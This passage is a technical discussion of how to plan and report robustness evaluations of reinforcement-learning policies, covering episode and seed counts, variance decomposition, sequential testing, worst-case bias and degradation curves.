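Suppose the pushing arm recovers from a jump in 60% of episodes, with returns around −12 (standard deviation 2), and fails in the rest, with returns around −40 (standard deviation 4). The mean is −23.2, but almost no episode has a return near that. The standard deviation is 14, and 96% of the variance comes from the gap between the two groups. The policy does one of two quite predictable things, but reporting "−23 ± 14" makes it look mediocre and erratic.

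With few episodes, the interval can also be badly wrong. A policy that succeeds in 60% of episodes will succeed in all five of five test episodes about 8% of the time (0.6⁵), and the 95% interval is then roughly −12 ± 2.5, far from the true mean. With 100 episodes this problem mostly disappears, because averages of that many returns follow a bell curve fairly closely even when individual returns don't.

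Even a precise mean doesn't show why one policy is better than another. A second policy that averages −20.4 may recover in 70% of episodes instead of 60%, or it may recover just as often but fail less badly, with returns around −33 in failed episodes. *Let's Play Again* recommends reporting a trained policy's scores as a distribution for reasons like this. A histogram would show which explanation is right, as would the success rate together with the mean returns of successful and failed episodes.

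The split is most pronounced at intermediate disturbance sizes. In this example, the standard deviation is about 6.5 when the arm recovers in 95% of episodes and 14.4 when it recovers in 50%. Reaching the same standard error therefore takes nearly five times as many episodes in the middle of the degradation curve as it does at small disturbances. Testers usually run the same number of episodes at every disturbance size, so the curve is least certain in the middle, where policies tend to differ.

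When the returns have two peaks, the success rate is the better main result to report, and the exact threshold hardly matters. For example, if the puck finishes either within 3 centimetres of the goal or more than 20 centimetres away, thresholds of 5 and 10 centimetres give the same success rate. If there is a single peak near the threshold, a small shift in the puck's final position can change the success rate a lot, so the mean distance is more informative.

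Time to recovery becomes useful when nearly every episode succeeds. Two policies may both recover from 98% of small jumps, one in 15 steps and the other in 40. But episodes that never recover have no recovery time, and leaving them out of the average can make a policy that fails more often look faster. Suppose policies A and B both recover from easy jumps in 20 steps, but only B recovers from hard ones, in 60 steps. If half the jumps are hard, the average over successful recoveries is 20 steps for A and 40 for B, although B is never worse. Plotting the share of all episodes that have recovered by each step avoids this problem.

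### The worst few percent of episodes

Some tests report the mean of the worst 5% of episodes, the conditional value at risk mentioned in the first section. This measure needs far more episodes than an ordinary mean because it uses only five out of 100 episodes, or one or two out of 30.

If returns are normally distributed, the standard error of this tail mean is about 2.5 times that of the overall mean, so estimating the tail mean as precisely takes about six times as many episodes.

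The mean of the worst 5% of episodes is much harder to estimate when returns have two peaks. Suppose the arm fails in 3% of episodes and, for simplicity, that every success scores −12 and every failure −40. The worst 5% is then three-fifths failures and two-fifths successes, so its true mean is −28.8. A test of 100 episodes has a 5% chance of containing no failures, which gives a tail mean of −12, the best possible value, and an 18% chance of containing five or more, which gives −40, the worst possible. Each failure counts 20 times as heavily as in the overall mean, so for large samples the standard error is 20 times as large and equal precision takes 400 times as many episodes. With 10,000 episodes, the standard error is still about 1.

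If the failure rate is well above 5%, the estimate becomes stable but is no longer informative about robustness. The worst 5% of episodes are then all failures, so the estimate reflects only how bad the failures are. A policy that fails in 10% of episodes and one that fails in 60% both score about −40. With a few hundred episodes, a tester will usually learn more from the failure rate, with its interval, and the mean return of the failed episodes.

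### The lowest of ten and the best of five

A worst-case score is the lowest of several measured averages, each with some chance error, so it tends to come from a disturbance on which the policy scored below its true average by chance. If the disturbances are equally hard and the errors are independent, the worst-case score is expected to fall below the true average by about 1.2 standard errors with five disturbances, 1.5 with ten and 2.5 with 100.

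This bias can reverse a ranking, because its size depends on the shape of the policy's results. Take two policies tested on ten disturbances with 30 episodes each:

| Policy | True success rates | True worst case | Average observed minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% on all ten | 70% | 57% |
| B | 90% on nine, 62% on one | 62% | about 62% |

Policy A performs equally well under all ten disturbances, so any of its ten averages can come out lowest by chance, which biases its minimum downward. Policy B's minimum has almost no bias because it nearly always comes from the one disturbance that is clearly hardest. Comparing the two minimums therefore puts A at an unfair disadvantage.

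Tanabe and colleagues used this kind of score with 30 episodes at every grid point, so their worst-case returns are probably somewhat low. The bias may be small, since the hardest physics settings often lie at a corner of the grid. The gap they found on the four-legged robot was also large.

Reporting the highest success rate among several policies tends to overestimate the chosen policy's true rate, as it does when picking the best of ten tuned settings. If five policies all have a true success rate of 60% and each runs for 20 episodes, the highest observed rate averages about 72.5%.

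The tester can fix both problems by using one set of episodes to choose the worst disturbance or the best policy, then running new episodes with new evaluation seeds and reporting only those. In the example, A would then score 70% on average and B 62%, which is the right order. Kumar and colleagues did this with SMERL, but they chose using one episode per policy, so they may not always have picked the best policy.

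A worst-case score from fresh episodes can still be too high, because the disturbance that scored lowest in the first set of episodes may not be the worst one. Running more episodes in the first set makes this less likely. When two or three disturbances are nearly tied, the tester can run fresh episodes on all of them and report each result, since reporting only the lowest would bring back some of the bias.

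### Choosing the number in advance

A small pilot test provides the spread that the calculation needs:

1. Run about 30 to 50 episodes at each disturbance size and calculate the standard deviation s of the scores.
2. Decide on the half-width h that the result should have, or on the smallest difference D between two policies that would matter.
3. Calculate n = (1.96s/h)² for the half-width. To detect a difference of D 80% of the time, with separate episodes for each policy, calculate n = 15.7(s/D)² per policy.
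4. Run n new episodes and leave the pilot out of the result.

With a standard deviation of s = 14, a confidence interval with a half-width of 1.5 requires 335 episodes, and detecting a difference of 3 requires 342 per policy. For a success rate, s = 0.5 is always safe and gives 385 episodes for a half-width of 5 percentage points. If the true rate is 0.9, 139 are enough. Excluding the pilot episodes from the final score adds little simulation time and lets the tester also use them to find the worst disturbance without biasing that score.

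The pilot can underestimate the spread, especially when failures are rare. With a failure rate of 3%, 40% of 30-episode pilots contain no failures. The measured standard deviation of the returns then reflects only the successes, and the calculated n can be several times too small. For success rates, 30 successes out of 30 give s = 0 and therefore n = 0. A sensible correction is to plan with the success rate at the lower end of the Wilson interval, here 89%, which gives about 155 episodes for a half-width of 5 points.

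### Stopping when the result looks good

Instead of fixing n in advance, a tester might run 20 episodes, check whether the difference between two policies is significant, and add 20 more if it isn't. This makes false findings much more likely, because each check is another chance to get a significant result by luck. If two policies are equally good, a single test at the 95% level finds a difference 5% of the time, but checking after every 20 episodes, up to ten times, finds one about 19% of the time. A tester can do this without meaning to cheat, and readers can't tell from the final interval that it happened.

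In *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?*, Snyder, Hancock and colleagues (2025) developed STEP, a method for testers who want to check results during testing. The tester fixes the acceptable false-positive rate and the maximum number of trials beforehand. After each pair of trials, the tester applies a precomputed rule to the two policies' success counts and either declares one policy better or continues. The rule spreads the permitted risk of a false positive over all the possible stopping points, so the overall rate stays within the limit. If the trials run out without enough evidence, the test ends without declaring either policy better.

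In experiments, STEP needed up to 32% fewer trials than the best existing sequential methods, with the largest reductions when the two policies performed similarly. It was designed for real robots, where, according to its paper, 10 to 60 trials per setting is typical because people have to reset the scene by hand. It works for any policy with pass-or-fail results, but it assumes independent trials. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) also found that sequential tests reached decisions with fewer evaluations than fixed batches. Scores that gave partial credit for a partly completed task could reduce the number of evaluations even more than pass-or-fail scores.

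In simulation, where a thousand episodes may take minutes, it is usually simpler to fix the number of episodes in advance. A tester who still wants to check early can plan five looks and require 99% confidence at each, which keeps the overall chance of a false finding at or below 5%. Even with a valid stopping rule, the gap measured at an early stop is too big on average, because early stopping tends to happen when luck has enlarged the difference. If the size of the gap matters as well as its direction, the tester needs fresh episodes to measure it.

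## How many training seeds are needed, and how do they combine with episodes?

The calculations in the previous section apply to one trained policy. A claim about a training method also has to allow for differences between training seeds, which running more test episodes does not average out. The tester therefore has to choose both N, the number of policies trained from different seeds, and M, the number of test episodes for each policy.

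### Two levels of chance

Write X_ij for the score of policy i in episode j, and split it into three parts:

X_ij = J + aᵢ + e_ij.

Here J is the method's average performance under the chosen disturbance, aᵢ is the difference between policy i's true performance and J, and e_ij is the difference between policy i's score in episode j and its true performance. The seed variance is the variance of aᵢ, and the episode variance is the variance of e_ij, averaged over policies.

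The estimate of J is the average of all N × M scores. It misses J by the average of N values of aᵢ plus the average of N × M values of e_ij. Averaging n independent values divides their variance by n, so the variance of the estimate is

seed variance / N + episode variance / (N × M).

Bjorck, Gomes and Weinberger derive the same formula in *Is High Variance Unavoidable in RL?* (2021). It assumes independent training runs and, for any given policy, independent test episodes. More seeds shrink both terms, while more episodes shrink only the episode term.

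Suppose a method's policies succeed in 60% of episodes on average, and their true success rates have a standard deviation of 0.15. The seed variance is then 0.15² = 0.0225. A single pass-or-fail score from a randomly chosen policy has a total variance of 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24, so the episode variance is 0.24 − 0.0225 = 0.2175. The half-widths in the table use Student's t, with degrees of freedom set by the number of seeds.

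| Seeds | Episodes per seed | Seed term | Episode term | Standard error | 95% half-width |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100 | 0.0045 | 0.00044 | 0.070 | 0.20 |
| 5 | 1,000 | 0.0045 | 0.00004 | 0.067 | 0.19 |
| 25 | 20 | 0.0009 | 0.00044 | 0.037 | 0.08 |

Spreading the original 500 episodes over 25 policies instead of five nearly halves the standard error, while running ten times as many episodes on the same five policies hardly changes it.

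If every policy runs from the same panel of starts, that panel may by chance be easier or harder than usual for all the policies at once. The formula then needs another term, equal to the variance across starts of the policies' average score, divided by the number of starts. Only a larger panel reduces this term, because training more policies or repeating episodes from the same starts leaves it unchanged.

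### Why 500 episodes aren't 500 independent results

Treating the 500 episodes from five policies as independent gives a standard error of √(0.24/500) = 0.022, less than a third of the correct 0.070. The 500 episodes estimate the method's average only as precisely as about 49 episodes would if each came from a separately trained policy.

This mistake produces many false findings. If two methods are equally good and the tester runs five policies of each for 100 episodes, a pooled test at the 95% level will show a difference about 54% of the time, instead of the intended 5%.

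Ashlag and colleagues' wall test used 25 policies with 200 episodes each. With the variances in this example, that design has a standard error of 0.031. Pooling the 5,000 episodes as if they were independent would give 0.007.

To calculate the standard error correctly, the tester averages each policy's episodes, then calculates the standard deviation and standard error of the N averages as usual. The variance of these averages is seed variance + episode variance / M, so dividing it by N gives the full formula without estimating the two variances separately.

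Planning a later test does require separate estimates of the variance between seeds and the variance between episodes. To estimate the seed variance, the tester can calculate the variance of scores within each policy, average it over policies, divide by M, and subtract the result from the variance of the policies' averages. Skipping the subtraction can make training look much less reliable than it is. In the example, with ten episodes per policy, the standard deviation is 0.21 for the policies' averages but only 0.15 for their true success rates.

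### The cheapest split

Let c_t be the cost of training one policy and c_e the cost of one test episode. A test with N policies costs N × (c_t + M × c_e), so a budget B pays for N = B / (c_t + M × c_e) policies. Putting this into the variance formula gives

(seed variance + episode variance / M) × (c_t + M × c_e) / B.

After multiplying out, only two parts depend on M. One is seed variance × c_e × M, which grows with M, and the other is episode variance × c_t / M, which shrinks. Their product is constant, so their sum is smallest when they are equal, at

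M = √((c_t / c_e) × (episode variance / seed variance)).

If training one policy uses as much of the budget as running 1,000 episodes, the example gives M = √(1,000 × 0.2175 / 0.0225), or about 98 episodes per policy. The total budget doesn't appear in the formula, so a tester with a larger budget should train more policies and keep M the same.

The number of episodes doesn't have to be exact. For the same budget, using half or twice as many raises the standard error by only about 2%, but using 10 or 1,000 raises it by nearly 30%.

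Measured variances can differ greatly between tasks. Bjorck and colleagues estimated both variances from ten training runs with ten test episodes each, using DrQ-v2, an algorithm that learns control from camera images. They trained each policy for 1,000 episodes, so simulating one training run takes as much computation as 1,000 test episodes. The last column applies the formula with that ratio. Network updates add to the computation for training, so the best M would be somewhat higher in practice.

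| Task | Seed variance | Episode variance | Best M |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walker | 80,003 | 1,922 | 5 |
| Hopper | 9,774 | 451 | 7 |
| Acrobot (two-link pendulum) | 5,711 | 11,183 | 44 |
| Finger turning an object | 55,216 | 143,763 | 51 |
| Reaching arm | 35,232 | 176,212 | 71 |

For the walker, five episodes per policy are enough because almost all the variance is between policies. For the arm, episodes of the same policy vary much more.

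For the arm, it is worth running 100 episodes per policy rather than 10, although Bjorck and colleagues conclude that running more than ten brings only minor gains. With ten seeds, the arm's standard error is about 20% larger with 10 episodes per policy than with 100. Achieving the precision of 100 episodes with only 10 would take 43% more policies, whereas the extra 90 episodes per policy add only 9% to the budget at this cost ratio.

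A robustness test usually covers several disturbance sizes, and the same trained policies can be used for all of them. With ten sizes, raising M by one adds ten episodes per policy. Training a policy then takes 100 times as much compute as raising M by one, down from 1,000 times, and the best M in the example falls to about 31 per size.

If the policies already exist, the tester no longer has to account for training and can run enough episodes to make the episode term small compared with the seed term. In the example, about 100 episodes per policy reduce the episode term to a tenth of the seed term, and more episodes would do little to support a claim about the method.

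The split formula also doesn't account for uncertainty in the measured spread. If the budget allows only two policies, there is one degree of freedom and the 95% multiplier is 12.7, so the interval is so wide that it is almost useless, even if M is ideal.

### How many seeds a comparison needs

To compare two methods, let d be the difference between their true averages divided by the standard deviation of the policies' averages. Detecting the difference 80% of the time at the 95% level takes about

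N = 16 / d²

seeds per method. This is the earlier formula for episodes, n = 15.7(s/D)², with policies in place of episodes. The factor comes from 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)². The 2 is there because both methods' averages are uncertain, 1.96 sets the rate of false findings, and 0.84 sets the 80% chance of detection.

In the example, with 100 episodes per policy, the standard deviation of the averages is √(0.0225 + 0.0022) = 0.157. Detecting a difference of 20 percentage points takes about 10 seeds per method. A difference of 10 points takes about 39 seeds, and 5 points takes about 155.

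The standard deviation used to choose the number of seeds must be measured across separate training runs. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a study of reinforcement learning on already trained models, warns against using the variation between checkpoints of one run or between test questions instead. Its standard deviation between seeds is about 0.05, so detecting a gain of 5 percentage points takes 16 seeds per method, a gain of 3 points takes 44, and a gain of 2 points takes 99.

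The rule is slightly optimistic for small numbers of seeds. *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Statistical Comparisons of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer, 2019) simulated many comparisons with a known true difference. The table shows how often Welch's t-test detected that difference when scores followed a bell curve. This test divides the difference between two averages by its standard error and allows the two methods' scores to have different spreads.

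| Seeds per method | d = 0.5 | d = 1 | d = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5% | 12% | 37% |
| 5 | 9% | 27% | 77% |
| 10 | 19% | 55% | 99% |
| 20 | 34% | 86% | over 98% |

With three seeds, as in the SMERL experiments, a test would usually miss even a difference of two standard deviations. A non-significant result from so few policies is therefore weak evidence that the methods are equally robust.

Colas and colleagues also trained 192 policies with each of SAC and TD3 on a simulated cheetah, many more than most studies train. SAC's average score was 0.93 standard deviations higher. They estimate that detecting this difference takes 10 to 15 seeds per method, but the rule gives 18, which is safer. The shape of the score distributions is unlikely to explain the discrepancy, because in their simulations with skewed or two-peaked scores, ten seeds detected a slightly larger difference (d = 1) less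 than 70% of the time.

They recommend Welch's test because its false positive rate stayed closest to the intended level among the tests they compared. However, when one method's scores were strongly skewed, that rate could still reach about 10% instead of 5%. They suggest requiring 99% confidence if the distributions are in doubt, which calls for more seeds.

### Estimating the spread from a pilot

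The tester needs the standard deviation before choosing N, so a pilot with a few training runs is useful. *How Many Random Seeds?* (Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer, 2018) compares, as an example, two versions of DDPG, a widely used algorithm for continuous control. One version explores by adding noise to the actions and the other to the network's parameters.

Five runs of each method on the simulated cheetah gave average returns of 3,523 and 4,905, with standard deviations of 1,341 and 990. The difference was not significant under Welch's test. The power calculation gave a 51% chance of missing a true difference of that size with five seeds and a 19% chance with ten. With ten runs of each method, the difference in average return was 1,633 and was significant (p = 0.0037), meaning that two equally good methods would produce a gap at least this large less than 0.4% of the time.

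A small pilot can easily underestimate the spread. The 2018 study shows that if the measured standard deviation is 40% too low, a comparison that needs 17 seeds appears to need only 7. When scores are normally distributed, about one in six five-run pilots underestimates the standard deviation by at least that much. The study recommends at least 20 pilot runs and more seeds in the final comparison than the calculation gives.

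A pilot of twenty runs is larger than many complete studies. To use less compute, the tester can run the pilot on an established method and assume, cautiously, that the new one varies at least as much. The tester can usually keep the pilot policies in the final comparison if they were used only to estimate the spread. But if the tester continued because the difference looked promising, keeping them brings back the stopping problem described in the previous section.

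### Ten runs split into two groups

Researchers had noticed the effect of seeds well before these power calculations. In *Reproducibility of Benchmarked Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks for Continuous Control*, Islam, Gomrokchi and colleagues (2017) trained ten policies with TRPO, another common algorithm, changing only the random seed. They randomly divided the runs into two groups of five and compared the average learning curves. On the cheetah, the curves looked as if they came from two different algorithms (p = 0.0016, from t-tests averaged over training). On the hopper, the difference wasn't significant (p = 0.18).

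*Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (Henderson, Islam and colleagues, 2017) presents the cheetah experiment again with identical statistics, so the two papers count as one piece of evidence. The result shows that a seed effect can look like a difference between methods, but not how often this happens. Ten runs can be split into two groups of five in 126 ways, and in some of those splits the groups will differ greatly by chance.

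Colas and colleagues (2018) measured how often statistical tests find a difference between groups of runs of the same algorithm. They repeatedly drew two random groups from 42 runs of the same DDPG version and tested for a difference. With five runs per group, Welch's test gave a false finding slightly more than 5% of the time, and a test that resampled the recorded scores did so about 10% of the time. In a separate example, two sets of five runs of identical DDPG code differed significantly under both tests, with p = 0.031 for Welch's. With five seeds, false findings are therefore uncommon if the test suits the sample size, but there is little chance of detecting a real difference.

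Henderson and colleagues also found that the uncertainty depends on the algorithm and the robot. With five seeds, the 95% interval ran from 3,664 to 6,574 for DDPG on the cheetah, but only from 2,854 to 3,076 for TRPO on the hopper. Resampled intervals from five runs tend to be too narrow, but these two differ enough to show that no single seed count suits every experiment.

They criticise papers that train many policies and report only the best. In the running example, averaging the five highest-scoring policies out of ten would raise the reported success rate from 60% to about 72%, although the method is no better. Islam and colleagues found published code that searches for the best seed.

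### Runs that never learn

A few failed training runs can cause most of the seed variance. Bjorck and colleagues used DrQ-v2 to train 40 policies on each of five tasks. They chose the tasks whose earlier results had varied most relative to their averages. On the walker task, the average return was 769 with a standard deviation of 350. Most policies learned to walk well, but several made no progress early in training and never recovered.

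These figures are consistent with about one run in five failing completely. At that rate, a study with three seeds has a 51% chance of including no failed run, and one with five seeds has a 33% chance.

In the failed runs, the network's outputs were so large that the robot's actions stayed at their limits, where the learning signal almost vanished. Bjorck and colleagues combined three changes to training, including one that limits the size of the values entering the network's final layer. Across 40 new runs, the walker's average return rose to 964 and its standard deviation fell to 6. Over all five tasks, the average standard deviation fell from 181 to 82 and the average return rose from 405 to 594.

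Seed variance is therefore partly a property of the training method, and reducing it means later comparisons need far fewer seeds, because the number required grows with the square of the standard deviation. Detecting a difference of 100 points between two methods would take about 190 seeds per method with the original walker's spread, but about 11 with a standard deviation of 82.

These results come from one algorithm and from tasks selected for high variance. Bjorck and colleagues also tested the changes on 16 additional tasks, which partly addresses the selection problem. Across all 21 tasks, the average standard deviation fell by more than half, although returns worsened on two.

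### Measurements from 2026

*CRAX* shows how quickly uncertainty falls as seeds are added. Averaged over its tasks and methods, the half-width of the 95% interval was about 90% of the mean with two seeds, 40% with three and 22% with five. With ten seeds, it was about 5% on the easiest tasks and 30% on the hardest. Each policy's score was an average over 128 test episodes.

The paper describes the benefit of using more than five seeds as small on most tasks. That is reasonable for a rough estimate of one method's average, but five seeds may be too few to compare methods. In simulations by Colas and colleagues, increasing the number of seeds from 5 to 20 raised the chance of detecting a difference of one standard deviation from 27% to 86%.

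Seed effects can also be small. *Beyond Success Rates* (2026) studied four algorithms that learn from recorded data to reach different goals. On four simulated tasks, the average variance of the success rate between seeds was between 0.0025 and 0.0043, or standard deviations of about 0.05 to 0.07. The true values may be lower, because variances calculated from measured success rates include some episode noise. For example, at a success rate of 0.5, testing on 100 episodes adds 0.0025 to the variance.

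If the true standard deviation were 0.06 instead of 0.15, the running example would need about 10 seeds per method, rather than 39, to detect a 10-point difference. A pilot on the same task is therefore a better guide than a general recommendation such as "use ten seeds".

Two policies trained the same way but with different seeds can also perform differently on real hardware. In *From 12 to 200 Demonstrations* (2026), a low-cost robot arm learned to grasp a ball from human demonstrations. With 100 demonstrations and the Diffusion Policy method, one seed produced a policy that succeeded in 6 of 10 episodes. Another seed's policy failed in all 10 episodes, and in all 10 again when the researchers repeated the test.

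Both policies missed with their first grasp. The better one then recovered and reached the ball in 7 of 10 episodes, while the other reached it in only 2 of 20. The better policy succeeded in 6 of its 10 episodes and the other in none of its 20. That split would be very unlikely if all 30 episodes had the same success probability, so the policies probably differed. But the study had only two seeds for each amount of training data, so the dip in performance at 100 demonstrations could, as the study says, be due to seeds and test runs rather than to the amount of data.

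### Does seed variance grow under disturbance?

None of these experiments compared seed variance with and without changed dynamics, so they don't establish whether it grows under disturbance. There are good reasons to expect that it often does.

When all policies almost always succeed on the normal task, their success rates can differ only slightly. If the average success rate is 98%, the variance across seeds can't exceed 0.98 × 0.02 = 0.0196. At an average of 50%, it can be as high as 0.25. A moderate disturbance lowers the average, so differences between seeds that were hidden on the normal task can appear. Under a very large disturbance, every policy fails and the variance shrinks again.

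In an extreme example, each trained policy always takes one route to the goal, and a wall blocks that route for 40% of the policies. Every policy succeeds without the wall, so the seed variance is zero. Adding the wall lowers the average success rate to 60%, but each policy succeeds either always or never, so the seed variance rises to 0.24 while the episode variance stays at zero. One episode per policy is then as informative as 1,000, and the standard error is 0.22 with five policies and 0.10 with 25. The standard policy in Eysenbach and Levine's wall test came close to this example.

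The spread in returns among the five SMERL cheetah policies described earlier rises and falls in a similar way. Their returns spanned 61 points with no force, about 1,000 at a force of 300 and 187 at 900. This is only weak evidence about seed variance, because all five policies came from the same network and the method deliberately made them different.

However, a lower average doesn't always come with more variation between seeds. In *Beyond Success Rates*, the more successful settings of two algorithms often varied more, while those of another algorithm varied less on two of the tasks.

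A tester who relies on a pilot on the normal task could therefore plan far too few seeds for a robustness test. The tester should estimate the seed variance at each disturbance size and plan for the size with the largest variance, or for the size the main claim depends on.

### The same seed number doesn't make a pair

Researchers often train two methods with the same seed numbers, such as 1 to 5, but that alone doesn't justify comparing the runs in pairs, because a training seed only starts a sequence of random numbers. Two policies can be compared in pairs on the same starting states because a starting state means the same thing for both.

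As with evaluation seeds, the random number sequence can shift, for instance because networks of different sizes need different numbers of random values for their initial weights. Even when the initial weights match, the methods' first updates may differ. The policies then take different actions and collect different data, so later random numbers affect different situations.

To test part of this, Bjorck and colleagues made ten combinations of initial weights and initial experience for each task, then started two training runs from each combination, with the remaining randomness independent. The two runs' scores were almost uncorrelated. The results gave no sign that some initial weights reliably led to better scores, though with only ten pairs per task, a modest correlation could have gone unnoticed.

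The robot-arm study's results for SmolVLA, another of its methods, are similar. No single seed number was consistently better across the different amounts of training data, but the test was borderline (p = 0.07), so it doesn't rule out a seed effect.

Colas and colleagues therefore treat runs of different algorithms as unpaired, which is the sensible default. Pairing unrelated runs gains no precision and, with few seeds, widens the interval. If the methods are very similar and carefully share their random events, the tester can plan a paired analysis and check whether the scores are correlated. A paired analysis needs about 7.9(s/D)² pairs of runs, where s is the standard deviation of the differences within pairs and D is the smallest difference that matters. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026), a guide to statistics in computing and electrical engineering, suggests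 estimating s from a pilot of about ten seeds.

Sharing starts and disturbances during the test is still worthwhile, even if the policies' training seeds have nothing to do with one another.

### Seeds used for tuning

The upward bias from picking the best of several settings, described earlier, is larger when each setting gets only a few training seeds. Suppose ten settings are equally good and each gets three seeds, with 100 test episodes per policy. In the running example, the average for one setting has a standard error of 9 percentage points, and the highest of the ten averages will be about 14 percentage points above the true rate.

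Fresh test episodes remove only about 1 point of this bias, the part due to luck in the original episodes. The other 13 points arise because the three policies were better than those the setting usually produces, and they disappear only when the researcher trains new policies. Reusing the same seed numbers with the same settings may reproduce exactly the same lucky policies.

The final comparison therefore needs training seeds that weren't used in tuning, and so does the baseline if the researcher tuned it too. Bjorck and colleagues did this for most of their comparisons, using different seeds for each experiment but reusing the baseline's runs. They chose their changes to training from experiments with ten seeds, then evaluated the combined changes with 40 other seeds.

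Colas and colleagues write in a footnote that the seed "is not an hyperparameter", meaning that it isn't a setting to optimise. Someone who needs just one good controller can still reasonably train ten policies and install the best, after confirming its performance with new test episodes. Those episodes measure only the performance of the selected policy. To evaluate the whole procedure, the researcher would have to repeat it several times, training ten new policies each time, and count each selected policy as one observation.

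## How should results and their uncertainty be reported?

A method's degradation curve shows the average score of its policies at each disturbance size. The table gives the curves for two hypothetical methods on the pushing arm, where the score is the percentage of episodes that succeed after the puck jumps.

| Method | 0 cm | 5 cm | 10 cm | 15 cm | 20 cm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 96 | 90 | 72 | 40 | 12 |
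| B | 84 | 80 | 70 | 52 | 30 |

The score at 0 cm is the nominal level, where A leads by 12 points. The slope shows how fast performance falls. Between 10 and 15 cm, A loses 6.4 points per centimetre and B loses 3.6.

The curve also gives the jump size at which success drops below a chosen threshold. With straight lines between the measured points, A drops below 50% at 13.4 cm and B at 15.5 cm, so B looks more robust. The ranking depends on the threshold, however, because A drops below 75% at 9.2 cm and B at 7.5 cm, which makes A look more robust. Someone who knows how far bumps usually move the puck can compare that distance with these figures.

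The area under the curve, divided by the width of the tested range, is the average success rate over that range. From 0 to 20 cm, this average is 64% for A and 65% for B, but from 0 to 15 cm it is 77% for A and 73% for B. Testers should therefore choose the threshold and the range before they see any results.

Some policies' performance may stay above the threshold throughout the tested range. Leaving these policies out would make the method look worse than it is. The tester can record them as "more than 20 cm" and report the median over all policies. If they make up fewer than half of the policies, the median doesn't depend on their exact values.

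An average curve can have a shape that no single policy has. Suppose five policies always succeed up to 6, 8, 10, 12 and 14 cm respectively and always fail beyond that. Their average falls from 100% to 0% in steps of 20 points, which looks like a gradual decline even though every policy fails abruptly. Patterson and colleagues found a similar difference in learning curves, which plot performance during training. Among 50 DQN runs, the curve of the median run fluctuated considerably more than the average of all 50. Drawing each policy's curve as a thin line behind the average shows such differences.

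### Drops and nominal performance

The drop in score can be absolute or relative, and the two can rank policies differently. If one policy falls from 90% to 70% and another from 50% to 35%, the first loses more points (20 against 15) but a smaller share of its nominal score (22% against 30%). The first policy still scores higher after the disturbance, which neither drop shows.

A relative drop is meaningless for returns with an arbitrary zero point. Suppose a disturbance lowers a *Pusher* return from −12 to −24, a drop of 100%. Adding a constant reward of 1 at each of the 100 steps changes the returns to 88 and 76. The arm moves as before and the absolute drop is still 12, but the relative drop is now 14%.

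Methods are harder to compare when their settings trade nominal performance for robustness. The table shows two hypothetical methods, each trained with a weak, a medium and a strong bonus. Each cell gives the success rate without a jump and then with one.

| Bonus | Method X | Method Y |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 96%, 40% | 95%, 52% |
| Medium | 92%, 55% | 90%, 60% |
| Strong | 80%, 66% | 78%, 64% |

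Comparing X with a strong bonus to Y with a weak one would show X performing 14 points better after a jump. But when both methods have a nominal success rate of about 95%, Y performs 12 points better. Testers can avoid this problem by matching the methods on nominal performance or by showing several settings of each.

Ashlag and colleagues used a form of matching: they chose the largest coefficient that reduced nominal performance by less than 5%. The match is approximate because one method may lose almost 5% and another nothing. The measured loss is also uncertain. If its standard error is 3 points, a measured loss of 4 points may reflect a true loss of 8. The rule also compares methods at only one acceptable loss, so someone willing to accept a 15% loss might prefer a different method.

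Reporting results at several settings makes them useful to more readers. Ashlag and colleagues did this for state entropy, plotting success with and without the wall as they increased the coefficient. They don't describe a similar series for policy entropy, so their results don't show how the two bonuses compare at other levels of nominal success.

### What a shaded band means

Most degradation curves have a shaded band, which may show the spread between policies (the standard deviation) or the uncertainty of their average (the standard error or a 95% confidence interval). The table gives the standard error and the half-width of the 95% interval in units of the standard deviation between seeds. The final column gives the confidence level of a band half a standard deviation either side of the mean. All values assume that the policies' scores are normally distributed.

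| Seeds | Standard error | 95% half-width | Confidence level of a half-deviation band |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.58 | 2.48 | 52% |
| 5 | 0.45 | 1.24 | 67% |
| 10 | 0.32 | 0.72 | 85% |
| 25 | 0.20 | 0.41 | 98% |

The SMERL plots average over three seeds and show bands that extend half a standard deviation to each side. If success rates have a standard deviation of 15 points between seeds, such a band extends 7.5 points to each side, while the 95% confidence interval for the mean extends 37. With 25 seeds, the band would be slightly wider than the interval. Readers therefore need to know both the type of band and the number of seeds to interpret it.

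Standard error bars also make results look more certain than they are. With three seeds, the bars contain the true mean only 58% of the time. Patterson and colleagues draw them beside several 95% intervals only to show how much narrower standard error bars can be.

Neither kind of interval for the mean predicts how the next trained policy will perform. Patterson and colleagues recommend using a tolerance interval for that, which contains a stated share of all policies with a stated confidence. They used 50 runs for an interval meant to contain 90% of policies with 95% confidence. Without an assumption about the shape of the distribution, such an interval requires at least 46 runs, and with 46 it extends from the lowest score to the highest. With more runs, a tolerance interval approaches the true spread between policies.

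### Leaving out the extremes

Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, studied how to summarize results when each method has only a few runs on many tasks. They ran several algorithms 100 times on each of 26 Atari games, then drew smaller samples from these runs to measure how much the usual summaries varied. The median over games was still quite uncertain with 50 runs per game.

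They recommend the interquartile mean instead. For N runs on each of M tasks, it takes four steps:

1. Rescale the scores so that tasks are comparable. In Atari, 0 usually stands for random play and 1 for an average human.
2. Put all N × M scores in one list and sort them.
3. Remove the lowest quarter and the highest quarter.
4. Average the rest.

A few games with very high scores can dominate an ordinary mean, while a median stays the same even if a method scores zero on nearly half the games. The interquartile mean avoids both problems, and in the Atari data its confidence intervals were much narrower than the median's.

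For a robustness test on one task, however, the quarter of scores at the bottom may be the most important part of the result. Suppose eight policies of one method have these success rates after a 10-centimetre jump:

5, 62, 70, 74, 78, 80, 84, 91.

The mean is 68%. The interquartile mean, which leaves out the two lowest scores (5% and 62%) and the two highest (84% and 91%), is 75.5%. If the failed policy had scored 60% instead of 5%, the mean would rise to 75%, but the interquartile mean would not change.

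Patterson and colleagues make this objection with examples from DQN. In a spacecraft landing task, some policies flew away from the landing site and collected huge penalties. In another task, some learned to jump off a cliff immediately. Removing these runs makes the estimate more stable but hides a fault in the algorithm. They consider the interquartile mean most useful across collections of tasks, where it limits the influence of tasks that are trivial or nearly impossible, and report that Agarwal and colleagues intended it for this purpose.

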